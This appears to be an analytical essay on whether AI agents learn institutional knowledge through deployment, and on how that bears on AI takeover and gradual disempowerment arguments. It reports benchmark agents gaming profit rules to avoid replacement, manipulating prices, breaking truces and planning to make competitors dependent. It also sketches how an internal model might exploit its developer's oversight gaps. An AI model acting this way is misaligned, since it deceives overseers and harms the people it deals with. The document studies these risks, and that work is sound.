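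The pizza result also suggests pooling experience at a level between the sector and the office. A ministry with 200 branches could train a private model on the records of all of them, much as pizza stores with the same owner learn from each other. The model would benefit the ministry's new branches but not other ministries.

Darr, Argote and Epple also found that the stores' knowledge faded rapidly. Researchers often represent this with a stock of knowledge K that shrinks a little each week and grows with new production:

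K this week = λ · K last week + production this week

If λ were 0.85, only about half of the stock would remain after four weeks. Pizza shops lose knowledge when cooks leave for other jobs, but an AI system keeps its weights and notes, so an agent should lose less in this way. Its knowledge still goes out of date when the finance officer retires, and new records from other offices won't show what her successor wants.

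Knowledge might fail to spread between stores just because people don't talk to each other. Surgeons who operate at several hospitals avoid that problem because they take their experience with them. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, examined 38,577 heart bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals. They compared patients' death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were, with the number of operations the surgeon had recently done at the same hospital and elsewhere. Surgeons who had recently operated more at a hospital got better results there, but more operations elsewhere made no significant difference. Huckman and Pisano suggest that surgeons benefit from getting to know a particular hospital's resources, which would include its staff and equipment.

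This is some of the best evidence for Lee's claim that knowledge isn't fungible. But the surgeons were already fully trained, so it shows only that a few more operations elsewhere added little to what they knew. Their years of general training clearly carried over to every hospital, since otherwise no hospital would let a visiting surgeon operate. A model trained on 1,000 purchasing departments might similarly have learnt most of the general knowledge already, and most of its remaining mistakes might come from not knowing local facts.

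A surgeon who works at two or three hospitals sees too few to learn how hospitals tend to differ, but a model could learn from thousands.

### How a model spread good practice in customer support

In those two studies, people had to carry the knowledge themselves. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied what happened when a language model carried it instead. Its data covered 5,172 customer support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from American small businesses for a large software company. Some worked for the company and others for its subcontractors.

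The assistant, built on GPT-3, suggested replies that the workers could use, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on past conversations labelled with their outcomes, such as whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took, and had given more weight to conversations by the best workers. The developer wanted the model to pick up habits that are hard to put into rules, such as how to calm an angry customer.

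Only two people gave the training sessions for the tool, so members of the same team got access in different months. This allowed Brynjolfsson and colleagues to estimate its effect with the equation

y_it = δ_t + α_i + β · AI_it + γ · X_it + ε_it

where y_it is the number of problems that worker i solved per hour in month t. The term δ_t accounts for anything that affected everyone that month, α_i for the worker's usual performance, and X_it for time in the job. AI_it is 1 if the worker had the tool and 0 otherwise, so β measures what the tool added, and ε_it is whatever remains unexplained. The result was 0.30 extra problems per hour on top of 1.97, or 15 per cent. Before the researchers accounted for differences between workers and their time in the job, the estimate was 0.47.

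Less skilled and less experienced workers gained much more, about 30 per cent. Workers with two months' experience and the tool did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no tool. The best workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little. Workers kept some of the improvement when software failures interrupted the suggestions, so they had apparently learnt from the suggestions.

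The differences between topics are more informative about pooling than the averages. Gains were largest for moderately rare problems. One worker might see such a problem twice a year, while the whole workforce sees it every week, so the model is trained on far more cases than any one worker sees. On topics with too little training data, the tool made no suggestions. Similarly, pooling should help a lot with a purchasing problem that each office has once a year, but it shouldn't help with the finance officer's phone call, which comes up constantly in one office and never appears in the data from others.

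The study covers only one company, where everyone supported the same kind of customer. It shows that a model can pass knowledge between people, including the staff of different contractors, when they all need much the same knowledge. It doesn't test how well the model would have done at another software company with different products and customers. The Tencent experiment described earlier is better evidence on that question, because outside programmers gained at least as much as the company's own staff, though completing code is a much narrower job than customer support.

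Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that future models will have less to learn from if the best workers stop trying their own solutions. Even these workers followed the suggestions more and more closely, although this slightly lowered the quality of their work. Purchasing agents could cause the same problem. If they handled every dispute the same way in 10,000 offices, the records would never show whether another approach would have worked better.

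### What changes when a driverless car enters a new city

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has had to deploy one system in many unfamiliar places, and the system's design keeps shared and local knowledge partly separate. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company collects instructive cases from the whole fleet, labels them automatically, retrains its models and tests them in simulation. Detailed maps are an extra input that acts as a "mental memory" of the place, which leaves the car's computer free to process whatever is new, such as a detour. An office agent could work similarly, with general and sector-specific knowledge in its weights and a file about the finance officer in its context.

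If pooled experience helps in new places, Waymo should need less and less preparation for each new city. Its announcements don't give the amount of local driving before each launch, so most of the available evidence is about time. The table uses launch dates from Vital City's *Methodology*, the source notes to a project about Waymo in America.

| City | Public launch | Months since the previous launch |
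|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | October 2020 | |
| San Francisco Bay Area | August 2024 | 46 |
| Los Angeles | November 2024 | 3 |
| Austin | March 2025 | 4 |
| Atlanta | June 2025 | 3 |
| Miami | January 2026 | 7 |
| Dallas | February 2026 | 1 |

The gaps are a poor measure of preparation because Waymo works on several cities at once. Before it launched in Miami, for instance, it was preparing that city and four others. Fast Company's *Waymo's robotaxi service goes fully autonomous in 5 more US cities* (2025) reports that Waymo began driving in most of them in late May 2025 with a human supervisor in the car, and that by November it had removed the supervisor in Miami and was about to do so in the other four. Saswat Panigrahi, Waymo's chief product officer, told the magazine that the company had moved faster in Los Angeles than in Phoenix and San Francisco, faster in Austin than in Los Angeles,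 and faster still in Atlanta.

The fleet's experience grew quickly, from over 100 million miles in August 2025 (Waymo, 2025) to a later Waymo figure of 270 million. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) says that the company has to adapt its driver to fewer local peculiarities with every city. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said that Waymo took about eight years to go from its first fully driverless operation to having outside riders in four cities. Waymo had recently opened four new cities in one day.

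All of this fits the idea that experience carries over, but there are other explanations. Waymo also gained money, cars and practice in dealing with officials. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to paid rides within months, but that progress is much slower where there are no rules for robotaxis. The technology changed too, and Dolgov says the largest jump came between the early service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and the system that Waymo took to San Francisco. For that system, Waymo collected data from all over the United States, but it also replaced many small models with a design that relied much more on AI. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each of these factors contributed.

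Dolgov's account also fits the distinction between general and sectoral knowledge. He thinks less about cities than about conditions such as freeways, snow, fog and heavy traffic. Panigrahi compares crowds leaving a basketball game in San Francisco with crowds crossing the road from Miami Beach, and says highways look more alike across states than ordinary streets do. But experience from warm cities carries over poorly to cold winters, because winter driving requires heated sensors and different control on slippery roads. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo prepared its software for winter with separate training runs in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York.

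More miles in Phoenix wouldn't have replaced those winter runs. Similarly, a developer whose data come mostly from small firms may have plenty of general knowledge about institutions but lack experience with conditions that small firms don't present. Working in a ministry for the first time could therefore be harder for a model than working in one more small firm after a thousand others.

Even familiar conditions require some local work. Panigrahi says single intersections can have quirks that Waymo must map individually. When Waymo announced its plans for Sacramento, it began with people driving the cars manually so the system could learn the city. Dolgov says the company can't simply use its San Francisco driving system in London. Driving on the left is fairly easy for a computer, but Waymo still has to collect local data, specialise the system and test it.

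Roads are also easier to learn than offices. Engineers build them to common standards, and a car can map every street in a city without asking anyone's permission. Mapping a road doesn't change it, but the director at the transport agency may behave differently once he realises that an agent is keeping notes on him. The agent can also learn many of the facts about his office only from someone willing to share them.

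### Learning how to learn an institution

Pooling may still speed up the local part of the work, because an agent can learn how to find out what it doesn't know. Suppose a purchase request has stalled and nobody has explained why. An agent with little experience might think of 20 possible causes and consider them equally likely. If it checks them in random order, it will need 10.5 checks on average. Now suppose that records from 1,000 organisations show that five causes explain all such delays, with probabilities of 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 per cent. An agent that starts with the most common cause needs an average of

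0.40 · 1 + 0.25 · 2 + 0.15 · 3 + 0.10 · 4 + 0.10 · 5 = 2.25 checks

These numbers are also invented, and real offices always have a few causes that nobody has seen before. But in this example, the experienced agent finds the missing phone call in about a fifth of the time, without knowing anything about this finance officer in advance. It might even ask her whether she wants to discuss the budget code before it files anything.

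People become good at their jobs partly by learning when to ask questions. In the customer support study, the best workers asked more questions before offering a solution, so they didn't waste time solving the wrong problem. The AI assistant's developer hoped that training it on these workers' conversations would teach it when to ask clarifying questions. The study doesn't measure that skill separately, but less skilled workers who used the assistant began to write more like the best ones.

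Waymo uses a version of the same skill when it enters a new city. It compares the car's driving with a standard from earlier cities, looks for local differences, and adjusts the system only where needed. Much of this skill may belong to Waymo's engineers rather than to the car. An AI developer's engineers could likewise get better at setting up agents in new offices, and an outsider would have trouble telling this apart from improvement in the model.

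A cleaner test would train one model on records from 10 organisations and another on the same number of records from 1,000. The tester would then place both in new organisations and count how many requests and questions each needed before it worked as well as an experienced employee. If the second model started out better but improved at the same rate, it would have gained only general knowledge. If it also improved faster, it would have learnt something about how to learn an institution. Neither Tencent's experiment nor Waymo's record separates these two effects.

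If agents do learn this skill, scarce local data would delay, but not stop, an AI that tries to acquire power in a new institution. The delay could be short for facts that a colleague will mention when asked. It would be much longer for facts that come up only once a year, or that people tell only to those they have trusted for a long time. The skill would also help an AI whose training data contained no records of the target institution, so a ministry would get only partial protection from keeping its data private.

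### Can one model learn from everyone?

Distinguishing the three kinds of knowledge helps with the tension noted earlier in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Patel doubts that the specifics of one deployment can go into a shared training run, but he expects everyone's sessions to improve the model for all users.

Patel's objection seems right about some of his examples and too strong for others. He says a shared training run can't include knowledge of how an organisation fits together, how to work with its systems and people, and what commonly goes wrong. Much of what commonly goes wrong is probably the same in most organisations, or at least most of the same type, and a shared model could learn it. How this transport agency fits together is mostly specific to it.

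His prediction needs a similar qualification. Sessions from all users can improve a shared model's general and sectoral knowledge, but the gains should shrink as the model sees more of the same. It will learn much less from the 10,000th ordinary purchasing department than from the tenth. Patel imagines AI systems first improving at tasks close to those they trained on, then at tasks close to those, and so on. A model could therefore keep learning from new types of institution, if their owners allow it, after it has stopped learning from ordinary offices.

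Patel also expects the AI to learn from each user's earlier sessions, which requires office-specific knowledge. The September rule fits in a note that never leaves the agency. It is harder to write down how to tell that a particular manager's "let me think about it" means no, because that may depend on his tone, who else is in the room and how the last project went. Patel doubts that notes can pass on such skills. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try it once and leave notes for the next. But one office produces too little data to train such a skill into the model's weights with present methods.

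He suggests that a model might get round this by "dreaming", or building a simulation of what it has seen at work and practising in it. That could help an agent learn more from a few meetings with the manager, but it can't add facts the agent never observed. If the simulated manager agrees too easily, the agent would also practise the wrong lesson thousands of times. Until such methods work, an agent has to learn the manager's habits from whatever it can keep in its context. Learning from context worked better than weight updates in tests by Mirtaheri and colleagues, but those tests involved files and databases, which are much easier to interpret than a manager's behaviour.

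## What would agents not learn from ordinary work?

The transport agency's agent might file 500 purchase requests in a year without taking part in a decision about who controls the purchasing budget. Someone who wanted that control would have to win over department heads, bargain with those who stood to lose, and hold on to their support when something went wrong. Filing requests gives little direct practice in any of this. So the sixth premise of the reply from deployment, that agents' experience includes what acquiring power requires, could still be false even if agents do billions of tasks and what they learn carries over to new offices.

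### Tasks that nobody can rehearse

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel says that a task must be "grindable" as well as easy to check, meaning that a developer can run it many times from the same starting point. This is why he says agents can't practise on a real shop's checkout. Developers can build imitations of websites and office software for agents to practise on, though this takes a lot of labour. Patel expects fast progress once AI can build accurate imitations of programs like Slack and Gmail by itself.

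He sees no such solution for elections, court cases or new companies, which nobody can rerun. He asks what training exercise could make an AI as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson, who won a Senate seat in Texas in 1948, or as good at building a rocket company as Elon Musk. An AI would have to learn such skills from a few ambiguous experiences, which is what current training methods do worst.

Developers are betting that a model trained on enough repeatable tasks will learn to plan, notice mistakes and try something else, and that these abilities will carry over to tasks that nobody can repeat. Patel calls this an open empirical question. He sees a hint against it in a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models may do worse on long contexts if they were trained on short ones. Patel reasons that if skill doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones, it may not carry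 over from office work to building a business. A remark about context length is weak evidence for that conclusion, as he partly admits.

A developer could also try to simulate the institution. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated something much simpler, a network of 20 vending machines, using six months of sales records from 99 real ones. Vending machine customers, unlike people in an institution, don't form alliances or remember who let them down last year. When tested on eight later weeks, the model of customer demand predicted total sales to within 0.7 per cent, but its errors for individual machines in individual weeks added up to 47 per cent of sales. The researchers couldn't determine from the records how customers respond to prices, so they chose those numbers themselves.

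Negotiations are also hard to simulate. According to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), earlier business simulations that include bargaining with suppliers use language models to play the suppliers, so no two runs are alike. Two simulations based on real retail data are easier to repeat but leave out the bargaining. A simulated budget dispute would need opponents too, and a language model playing a director may not behave as a real director would.

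### Few cases and late results

Suppose a developer wants to know whether department heads win more contested budget transfers if they consult the losing department first. Let p₁ be the chance of success without consultation and p₂ the chance with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the developer needs about

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

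cases of each kind. If consultation raises the chance from 50 to 60 per cent, n is 384, or 768 cases in total. With the five usable transfers a year from the earlier rough estimate, the developer would need 154 years. If consultation raised the chance to 80 per cent, 72 cases and about 14 years would be enough.

Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that people are chosen at random to consult the other department. In real records, people may consult it mainly when they expect it to agree, which would make consultation look more effective than it is.

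Meanwhile the old cases go out of date. If each one loses 30 per cent of its value every year, the developer's stock can never be worth more than

5 + 5 · 0.7 + 5 · 0.7² + … = 5 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 17 fresh cases

If it also takes four years to find out whether a transfer helped the winner, the limit falls to about four, and collecting for another decade would hardly change that.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey, identifies the same two obstacles: too little contact with the real environment, and environments that change between deployments. Reinforcement learning has done best where neither applies. For example, a system that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo could practise in the game as much as needed, and the game stayed the same. But a health app that learns when to send reminders has to learn from its users, who may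 delete it if it experiments too much. An agent that experimented on the agency's director might likewise soon lose access to him.

But Lyndon Johnson learned politics without running in 768 elections. People can learn from a few contests because, besides seeing who won, they form explanations, hear other people's, and notice hundreds of smaller results along the way, such as which argument changed a donor's mind. The calculation therefore shows that final outcomes alone can't teach these skills. A model that can see and learn from explanations and intermediate results could need far fewer cases.

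### What people keep away from agents

Employers mostly delegate work that they can describe in advance and check afterwards. They can't do either with a struggle over who will run a department. At the transport agency, the agent might prepare the figures for a budget dispute between maintenance and ticketing, which the two department heads then settle over lunch. The agent's log contains a table, four days of silence and a request for a different table. A model trained on that log might get better at making tables, but it wouldn't see how the dispute was settled.

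Some conversations go unrecorded because nobody thinks to record them, and others because people choose to phone to avoid leaving a record. People are also likely to take work back from an agent in an emergency, when there is no time to explain the situation or correct a mistake. Developers would find it hard to estimate how much experience they lose in these ways, since they can't count unrecorded conversations, but the losses probably get worse as the stakes rise.

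Leaving conversations out of the log also makes the rest of it misleading. Suppose department heads consider 100 budget transfers, drop 60 after a colleague privately tells them the transfer won't work, and file 40, of which 36 succeed. The success rate in the log is 90 per cent, but only 36 per cent of the ideas led to a transfer. A model trained on the log would overestimate a new idea's chance of success, and it wouldn't learn that colleagues had already screened out 60 of the ideas. Adding logs from ten thousand more offices with the same habits would reinforce the error.

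### Institutions change when agents arrive

The transport agency's finance officer used to take a well-written justification as a sign that somebody had thought about the purchase. Once agents write all the justifications, she can infer very little from good writing, and she may start asking people to explain purchases in person. A model trained on experience from the earlier period would still learn to put its effort into the document.

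A simulated economy gives a small example of experience becoming outdated. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) had language model agents run six firms that grow, roast and sell coffee. In one experiment, the two competing roasters were told they would be replaced unless they reached a profit target within 30 days. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, they traded goods with each other at absurd prices in all three runs, because the accounting rules let each book a profit. Under a rule that marks overpriced stock down at the end of the period, they did so in one of three runs. When one of two other models ran the second roaster, the trades happened in three of six runs under the original rules and in none under the markdown rule.

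Changing one rule had made the old scheme mostly useless. But the two Astra agents then manipulated the market price that the new rule relied on. They held goods back from shops and sold them to each other at the highest price the rule would accept. So outdated experience may not hold back a capable agent for long when it can read the new rules. But the finance officer won't publish her rules, and she may not even notice that she has started to trust documents less.

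### How well do models persuade, bargain and manage?

AI performs very unevenly on tests of the relevant skills and does best at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes. AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by 7.

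The researchers used commercial models instructed to persuade by giving information, so models don't need training on millions of offices to gain this skill. AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds, but when the researchers held AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. Among people contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

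Someone building a coalition in an office has to keep the support of people who know her, talk to each other and can later change sides. Hackenburg and colleagues tested conversations between strangers, so their results are most relevant to winning a stranger's agreement in writing. They also note that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the people recruited for the study.

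Models seem weaker at bargaining. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two agents negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some trials, one side received a ranked list of what the other valued. A good negotiator would use the list to trade points they cared little about for something valuable. The agents understood the other side's priorities but often gave way without getting enough back. When only the seller had the list, the buyer got a better deal and the seller a worse one. The agents were older open models, so newer ones may do better.

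*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents in supply-chain negotiations with a mathematically ideal bargainer. The agents reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time, but took an average of 2.98 rounds, while the ideal bargainer needed 1.25. They achieved 95.4 per cent of the possible joint gain if delay caused no loss, but only 66.2 per cent if it did, compared with 96.4 per cent for the ideal bargainer.

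Managing a business combines many skills over a longer period. In AutoVend, agents started with 40,000 yuan and ran vending machines for 180 simulated days. In CoffeeBench, they ran a coffee roaster for 90. Both papers also tested a simple rule-based program.

| Who ran the business | AutoVend, final net assets (yuan) | CoffeeBench, net income (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 211,000 | 3,163 |
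| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 | 15,925 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 | 2,471 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 14,369 |

Four of the five models in AutoVend did worse than the program, as did three of the eight in CoffeeBench. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned more than any other model as a coffee roaster, partly because it offered farmers 15 per cent less than they asked and kept bargaining until they lowered their prices. But as a vending operator it ended with less than half the program's assets, and its machines were completely empty on a quarter of machine-days, often while the warehouse held suitable stock. The averages are rough because each model had only three runs, but the contrast is large, so skill at one simulated business evidently doesn't guarantee skill at another.

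The AutoVend agents also showed little sign of learning. They kept a notebook and could look up past sales, yet in 13 of 15 runs their assets grew more slowly late in the simulation than early on. One agent tried to send four machines more units of a product than the warehouse held, corrected itself, and made the same four requests five days later. Shi and colleagues caution that conditions changed during the simulation, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the agents failed to learn.

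But newer models are much better at this kind of work. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), which simulates a single vending machine, even the best models had runs that collapsed, for instance because an agent wrongly thought an order had arrived. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries. Claude Opus 5 turned $500 into an average of $11,182 in that version, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Real customers may be harder than simulated ones. Futurism describes an earlier trial in which an AI was given $1,000 to run a kiosk in a newspaper's offices and ruined the business with purchases that included a PlayStation and a live fish.

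### What ordinary work does contain

Large struggles consist partly of small negotiations, and ordinary logs contain many of these. For example, an agent might ask a supplier for a discount, be refused, and try again with a larger order. If one task in a thousand included something like this, the developer in the earlier estimate would have 50,000 usable examples a year, compared with five contested budget transfers. The results would also arrive within days. Models can improve with such practice. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) found that feedback and further training on human preferences substantially improved bargaining.

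More of this bargaining will leave a complete record if agents represent both sides. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, entirely in writing and without consulting the employees along the way. In parallel trials, a stronger model sold the same items for $3.64 more on average than a weaker one, and people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. But the participants were colleagues trading things like ping-pong balls and old bicycles, with money the company had given them. Nobody stood to lose a job or a department, so it isn't clear how much such practice would help in disputes with those stakes.

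Agents that assist executives and officials would see much more. An agent that manages a director's calendar has a record of who had lunch with whom. It may also write the follow-up email, and it can ask the director what the two department heads agreed. Software that transcribes meetings would fill in other gaps. Such agents could learn a lot about how people build support, though the director can still have conversations that no agent records. Organisations also have the most reason to withhold these agents' records from training.

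A model may be able to work out how to gain power over others by combining familiar tasks, even if it has never seen a complete power struggle. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that, in a vending simulation, Claude Fable 5 planned to supply a competitor with goods to make it dependent and control its prices. Supplying goods and setting prices are both ordinary tasks. The model might have invented the strategy or remembered it from a business book, since human firms have long done the same, and in either case it didn't have to learn it from doing the work.

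TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with competing agents, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi. Breaking a truce can be profitable in a simulation that ends after a year, but people in a ministry might remember it for the rest of their careers.

An AI might also acquire power without being good at office politics. It could rely on technical skill, money or human allies, and an ally who had spent twenty years in a ministry would already know whom to call. Patel's hard cases would then matter less. But allies will want to know what they are helping with, as Lee argued, and money is of little use in a budget dispute that two department heads settle privately.

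The sixth premise holds only in a fairly modest form. Ordinary deployment can teach AI many of the everyday skills used in acquiring power, such as reading procedures, asking for things, handling refusals and making small bargains, and agents that work for senior people can learn more. It can't be relied on to teach AI how to win rare, high-stakes contests that people settle off the record. An AI would have to work out how to win those from smaller cases, or learn it from people who already know.

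## Would the experience arrive before an AI tried to acquire power?

The last premise of the reply from deployment is that AI systems gain institutional experience before one of them tries to acquire power. Comparing dates can't settle whether this is true, because the system that makes the attempt may not be the one that did the work. Suppose version 5 of a model spends a year filing purchase requests at the transport agency and in 10,000 other offices. The developer trains version 6 on the records, and version 6 makes an attempt in its first week. Version 6 already has the experience from its training, although it has done little office work itself. But if the attempt comes from an experimental model that the developer has neither released nor trained on those records, that model has learnt nothing from the agents' year of work.

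The answer depends on whether the lessons have already reached the weights of the AI that tries to acquire power, or notes that it can read. Most possibilities fall into four cases.

| Order of events | What the system has to go on |
|---|---|
| Wide deployment and pooled training, then an attempt by a later model | Its predecessors' experience of many institutions |
| An attempt by a model used only inside its developer | Text, practice tasks and experience of one company |
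| An early attempt that fails for want of experience | Too little, though the failure leaves a record |
| People hand over control bit by bit, and no AI makes an attempt | Whatever deployment has taught it so far |

### A later model with its predecessors' experience

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Ajeya Cotra (2022) imagines a company called Magma that trains one model, Alex, to do research on a computer as human scientists do. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people, and then to earn rewards, often from human judges, on a wide range of tasks. Magma puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work on chips, software and other research, and keeps training Alex based on how well the copies do. In this story, Alex starts to affect the world and learn from the results when Magma deploys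 it.

Cotra argues that this ends badly if Magma races ahead, the training method keeps working as models grow, and the company takes only basic precautions. Human judges make systematic mistakes, so Alex gets more reward by looking good to them than by being honest. Once research moves too fast for people to follow, Alex can get even more by seizing control of its own rewards.

This story gives the reply from deployment less support than it seems to. Alex learns to plan and to handle unfamiliar situations in the lab, before it has any influence outside. Cotra largely assumes this ability, which a sceptic like Lee would dispute. The copies' later training comes from research tasks, which would teach them more about laboratories than about ministries. Cotra also imagines decades of innovation happening within months, which is too short for an agent to see many yearly budget rounds.

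But Cotra calls this a simplification. She mainly expects slower progress, with companies training large models continuously for years and no real line between deploying one model and training the next. The most advanced systems would then have had many years of training through the experience of their deployed predecessors. This is close to the reply from deployment, but it is a forecast that has only partly come true so far. Cursor and Keeta train on live use, but most business customers' records remain off limits for training by default.

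Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, builds the order into his argument. He has six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones:

1. By 2070, people will be able to build systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at some skill that confers power, such as science, political strategy or persuasion.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
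3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause enormous damage.
5. This will grow until people have permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave the whole chain a probability of about 5 per cent in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent a year later.

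The fourth premise requires deployment to come before the attempt to acquire power, but not by any particular length of time. Carlsmith counts a system as deployed once it moves out of testing and into a position of real influence. It could seek power a day later, with weights that haven't changed since it left the lab. So his argument can be sound even if the reply from deployment is wrong, provided that the system already has the skills it needs.

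Carlsmith also suggests that experience could cause an attempt. Someone who learns to hack into bank accounts becomes more likely to consider plans that involve doing so. Similarly, an agent at the transport agency might not consider diverting money until it learns that nobody checks invoices below 5,000 dollars. If attempts tend to start this way, the experience will usually come first. He thinks developers can control this more easily when a system's weights stay fixed than when it remembers and learns as it works.

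### An attempt from inside the developer

Carlsmith allows for an exception to his own ordering, in which a system breaks out of its training environment, or gains influence in some other way, before anybody decides to release it. He calls this "unintentional deployment". Such a system would know little about ministries or banks, but it might know its developer very well. AI companies use their own models and can record their staff, so an internal model could have studied the institution that is supposed to control it more closely than any other. It might know who approves changes to the code, which alarms the staff ignore, and when the security team is short-staffed.

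Carlsmith points out that a specialised system can be dangerous too, and that one skilled at hacking into computers and copying itself could spread widely. The scarcity of experience from government departments wouldn't prevent that. It could matter later, when the system needs money, electricity and people who don't switch it off. Its knowledge of one AI company would then be of little use in dealing with other organisations, much as a surgeon's practice at one hospital does little to improve their results at another.

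An unreleased model can still have experience, though. Before releasing each new version, the developer trains it on whatever deployment records customers allow it to keep. If the developer has pooled a lot of this data, the new model already has its predecessors' experience before release. The sceptics' argument applies to internal models only where cost, poor methods or a lack of permission has kept those records out of training.

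### Control that nobody takes

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI trying to take it. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people to do the work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP, and payment for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. If AI does the work, wages shrink and people have less influence as customers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that gain from these changes can spend some of their profits on influencing policy and public opinion, which makes the changes harder to reverse.

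Institutional experience determines which jobs an organisation can hand over to AI agents. The transport agency can let an agent draft purchase requests today, but it needs a person who knows about the phone call to get them approved. Once the agent knows about the phone call and the director's moods, it can handle the whole process without that person, and it learns more by doing so. Control can be lost this way without an AI trying to acquire power, so the experience doesn't have to arrive before an attempt. If it arrives late, the loss of control is delayed.

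People may lose experience at the same time, so an AI with a limited understanding of institutions could still come to understand them better than people do. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in human skills before AI can replace them, because they think it soon will. At the transport agency, this might mean that nobody hires a junior for the finance officer to train. When she retires, the agent's notes could be the best remaining account of how the office works.

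In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, they can't afford land or energy because AI systems outbid them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming that progress in AI continues without interruption. The data-scarcity barrier could be one such interruption. If agents can't learn the parts of management that people settle in informal conversation, organisations will keep needing managers, and those managers will keep some leverage.

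Kulveit and colleagues also argue that firms that insist on close human oversight lose to competitors that don't. This argument is more convincing for a software company than for a transport agency, which has no rival and can keep its finance officer for as long as somebody funds her post. But a government facing budget cuts might let her go anyway, and governments also compete with each other.

### Does adoption set the pace?

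In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his work with Sayash Kapoor (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the pace of adoption limits the pace of innovation. Models have finished learning from the internet, he says, and now need to learn by doing. People have to use a product before its developer can find out what goes wrong and fix it, and the product has to improve before more people will use it. Each round takes time because people have to change their habits and organisations have to rearrange their work, as factories did for electricity. Self-driving cars took decades, and Narayanan expects the wider effects of AI to take decades too.

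*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, quotes their observation that "much knowledge is tacit in organizations and is not written down". The reply from deployment starts from the same fact. Narayanan and Kapoor also agree with the reply that AI will have to get this knowledge through use, and disagree mainly about how long that will take.

Narayanan supports his view with figures on how little people use existing AI. About 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. He adds, in an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, that about a year after the first reasoning models came out, less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users and less than 7 per cent of its paying users were using one on a given day.

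Even a small share of working time can provide a lot of experience. If 160 million Americans each work 1,800 hours a year, 0.5 per cent of their time is 1.4 billion hours, or roughly 18,000 working lives. Most of those hours probably go on chatbots that get no information about the results. But a developer doesn't need every office to adopt its agents. In the earlier example about approval times, going from 40 agencies to 4,000 hardly improved the model's predictions. If a model can learn most of what offices have in common from a thousand early adopters, it makes little difference that the rest take another twenty years. This seems to be the main weakness of the speed-limit argument. The limit would still apply to what a model can learn only from the last adopters, which may include ministries and banks.

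Narayanan and Kapoor also don't claim certainty. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, they present their scenario as the median outcome, meaning they consider faster change as likely as slower change.

People in this debate often cite two contrasting trends. The share of American firms using AI has changed only slowly, according to the Census Bureau's survey. Meanwhile, the length of task that AI models can complete half the time has doubled roughly every three to four months since 2024, according to METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by the hours a skilled person would need to complete it.

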